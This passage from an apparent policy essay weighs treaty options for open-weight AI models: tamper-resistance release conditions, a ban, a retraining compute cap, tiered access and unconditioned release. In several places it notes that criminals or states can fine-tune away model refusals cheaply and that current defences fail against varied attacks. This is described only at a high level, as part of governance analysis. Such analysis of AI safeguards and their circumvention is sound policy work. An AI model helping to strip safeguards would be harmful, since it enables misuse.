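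The same critic compares open models to strong encryption. Most people don't use it, but its availability protects them because they can switch to it if they need to, and a government can't treat everyone who uses it as a suspect.

Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work without the ban and with far more private use, in the sense that it would be better than the alternatives proposed so far. When another reader warned that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes.

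Others in the discussion defended the ban, arguing that very few people run models at home, that governments will probably restrict capable open models under any plan, and that companies unable to compete on ability might compete on privacy instead.

The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Alexander, who is sympathetic to the plan, fears that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish research. That seems quite likely, because a government could impose the ban by giving orders to only a few companies, while the group expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose open research.

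Published research may also be a poor substitute for weights when people want to check a model. The group argues that training code and data are easier to audit than weights, which are for now "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". Commenters replied that researchers already have useful tools that need only the weights. One of the plan's authors then conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which the public couldn't fully audit.

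The release condition avoids these drawbacks for any model that meets it. A law firm could still run the model on its own servers, and a researcher could still study its internals.

Kokotajlo's reply is also compatible with such a rule in Plan A. If the plan can work without a ban, its control over chips must be the main safeguard against covert projects. The main risk from open weights would then come from smaller groups, which are the ones tamper resistance is most likely to stop.

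### A cap on retraining

The MIRI draft lets people keep using released models but limits how far they may retrain them. Scher and colleagues chose this approach because nobody can recall weights that are already public, but inspectors have some chance of finding a large training run.

A training cap applies regardless of which ability the state wants a model to have, so it would have covered the largest Hermes 4 run. It also extends to every unprotected model already in circulation, and inspectors can apply it by counting operations, without agreeing on a test of weapons knowledge.

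The training cap would not cover small runs. The s1 run, which taught a model long-form reasoning in 26 minutes, used one four-hundredth of the computing power that the draft treaty lets anyone use without reporting it. Catching a run of that size would require monitoring anyone who used a single H100 for seven hours, including university departments, small firms and some hobbyists.

Some readers already find the draft too strict. One objects that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe, and estimates that the biggest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored would need about two thousand years to complete a run that size. The objection is reasonable for training from scratch, but not for retraining.

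The cap would do little to prevent private misuse, because a criminal group can remove a model's refusals while staying far below the lowest threshold. Most legitimate users would also stay below it. The burden would fall on ambitious open developers, such as the makers of Hermes 4, whose smaller training run would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The training cap and the release condition work well together because the condition makes small training runs aimed at a listed harm less effective, and the cap limits large runs of every kind. Neither rule would stop a small run that improves a general skill such as programming.

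### Tiered release

Under tiered release, a model's risk determines how openly its developer may publish it. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a version in which assessors would decide whether developers can safely release a model of a given capability under current conditions, or what extra safeguards they would need. More advanced models would face stricter conditions. In high-stakes fields, developers might give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. The Centre acknowledges that this would take careful design.

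Supporters of tiers point out that most models pose little danger, so a single strict rule would burden all the harmless models to control a few dangerous ones. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) publication, experts agreed that broad access to the vast majority of models released by then had caused no known harm that outweighed the benefits, but that some future models might need more restrictive release.

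The Centre for Future Generations wants separate rules for open-weight models and ordinary open-source software. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that thousands of models with their safeguards removed already circulate.

The release condition could be one tier in such a scheme. The table is only an illustration.

| What examiners find | Who may have the weights |
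|---|---|
| The model stays far below the danger level even after retraining | Anyone |
| An unprotected version could become dangerous through retraining | Anyone, if the published version has a tamper-resistance certificate |
| The model is dangerous as it stands, or its protection fails | Verified users only, or nobody outside the company |

OpenAI's gpt-oss would probably fall in the top row, given the results of the company's own retraining tests. Tiers would make the condition cheaper because developers of such models would not have to pay for the full tests, which involve months of further attacks.

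Tiered access is less reliable against states than against private groups. A government could order a verified hospital or university to hand over the weights, or set up a front organisation to apply for them. A single leak would also end the restriction for everyone, because private groups could use a leaked copy as easily as states could.

A model that is safe to publish this year may become dangerous next year if someone finds a better way to retrain it, and by then nobody can move it to a stricter tier. The treaty would also have to set the boundaries between tiers, or each government could put its own companies' models in the most permissive tier.

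### Release without a condition

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying for the most expensive ones. They also argue that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

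The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as modified versions that are hard to trace, but they think a ban would be the wrong response. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can also be broken into or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If society relies on only a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

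The argument that unrestricted release helps defenders is a good one in cyber defence, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a defender needs vaccines and screening more than a copy of the attacker's model. Open weights also would not help other countries detect secret retraining.

The release condition is compatible with much of the letter, since it allows open release. EleutherAI, which helped build the filtered Deep Ignorance models, is among the signatories. The condition conflicts with the letter on timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, but a treaty rule must apply before release to have any effect on a state. The two sides might agree to count a successful attack in a pre-release test as a demonstrated harm.

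Alexander makes a separate case for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He expects open models to help criminals with hacking and possibly biological attacks. But he thinks governments are bad at preparing for disasters and quick to act after the first small one, so they would restrict open models before the damage became extreme. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives some warning. He thinks campaigning for an early ban would use up political support and fail anyway.

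He acknowledges that this could go wrong with bioterrorism. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one becomes possible.

Alexander's argument is even weaker for a cheating state. The state would try to hide its project, so other governments might see no early warning. If they restricted open models later, the state would already have a copy. Alexander accepts that governments should act early when the first sign of danger would come too late, and gives superintelligent AI as an example.

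Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Alexander, it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities. SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that the company ever wanted open models banned. Anthropic's position resembles the release condition, but it would need a standard for models that become dangerous only after retraining. Alexander also notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If that happens, few capable models would meet Anthropic's criterion.

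### American and Chinese policy

The US and Chinese governments have both promoted open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses and agencies can use them with data too sensitive to send elsewhere. The administration also hopes that American open models will become global standards. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from the same month, supports open-source communities to lower barriers to innovation, avoid duplicated investment and make AI more widely accessible.

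In 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and keep the option of restricting some future weights. The federal review planned in 2026 is voluntary and, according to Tech Policy Press, seems to leave out open-weight models.

Competition makes a strict rule harder to agree on. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba as closing the gap with American ones. If only one of the two governments restricted its companies, it would lose users and influence to the other country's companies. A treaty could remove that disadvantage by binding both sides.

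Support for open models may also be weakening in Washington and Beijing. Alexander reports that some in the Trump administration are wary of open weights because the best ones are Chinese, though they have not asked for a full ban. He also describes growing scepticism within the Chinese government. A release condition might appeal to officials who want some control but don't want to stop their companies from publishing models.

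### Combining the rules

The table compares the rules. The entry for the release condition assumes protection at least somewhat better than today's.

| Rule | Cheating by states | Misuse by others | Cost to legitimate users | Fit with the release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release condition | Slows retraining for listed harms | Stops some groups until someone breaks the protection | Slower releases and some loss of ability | Not applicable |
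| Ban on new open models | Removes new models to retrain, unless a state steals one | Leaves only older models | No private copies of new models | Makes it redundant for new models |
| Post-training cap | Limits large runs that inspectors can find | Little effect | High only for developers of large modifications | Works well with it |
| Tiered release | Weak if verified users leak the weights | Limits access to the riskiest models | Low for harmless models, high for restricted ones | Can include it |
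| No condition | No added barrier | Gives attackers and defenders the same models | None | Excludes it |

A ban would make the condition redundant for new models, but the condition could still be useful before the ban began. Plan A would exempt every open model released before 2030. The strongest of these would be the best models available for a covert project to retrain, so applying the condition to releases in the late 2020s would make the later ban more effective.

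The condition's effect also depends on how strict it is. In independent tests, no defence has yet strongly resisted varied attacks while keeping the model useful. If the treaty required protection against a state, it would block the release of nearly every capable model, as a ban would. Users would lose private copies without getting the published research that Plan A offers in return. If the treaty required only that protection survive a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the result would be close to unrestricted release.

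Drafters could also choose a tiered system for models that fail a strict test. Developers could let verified outside researchers study a failed model on the developers' own servers, without giving them the weights. The researchers could look for better protections, while a state would have to steal the weights before it could retrain them in secret.
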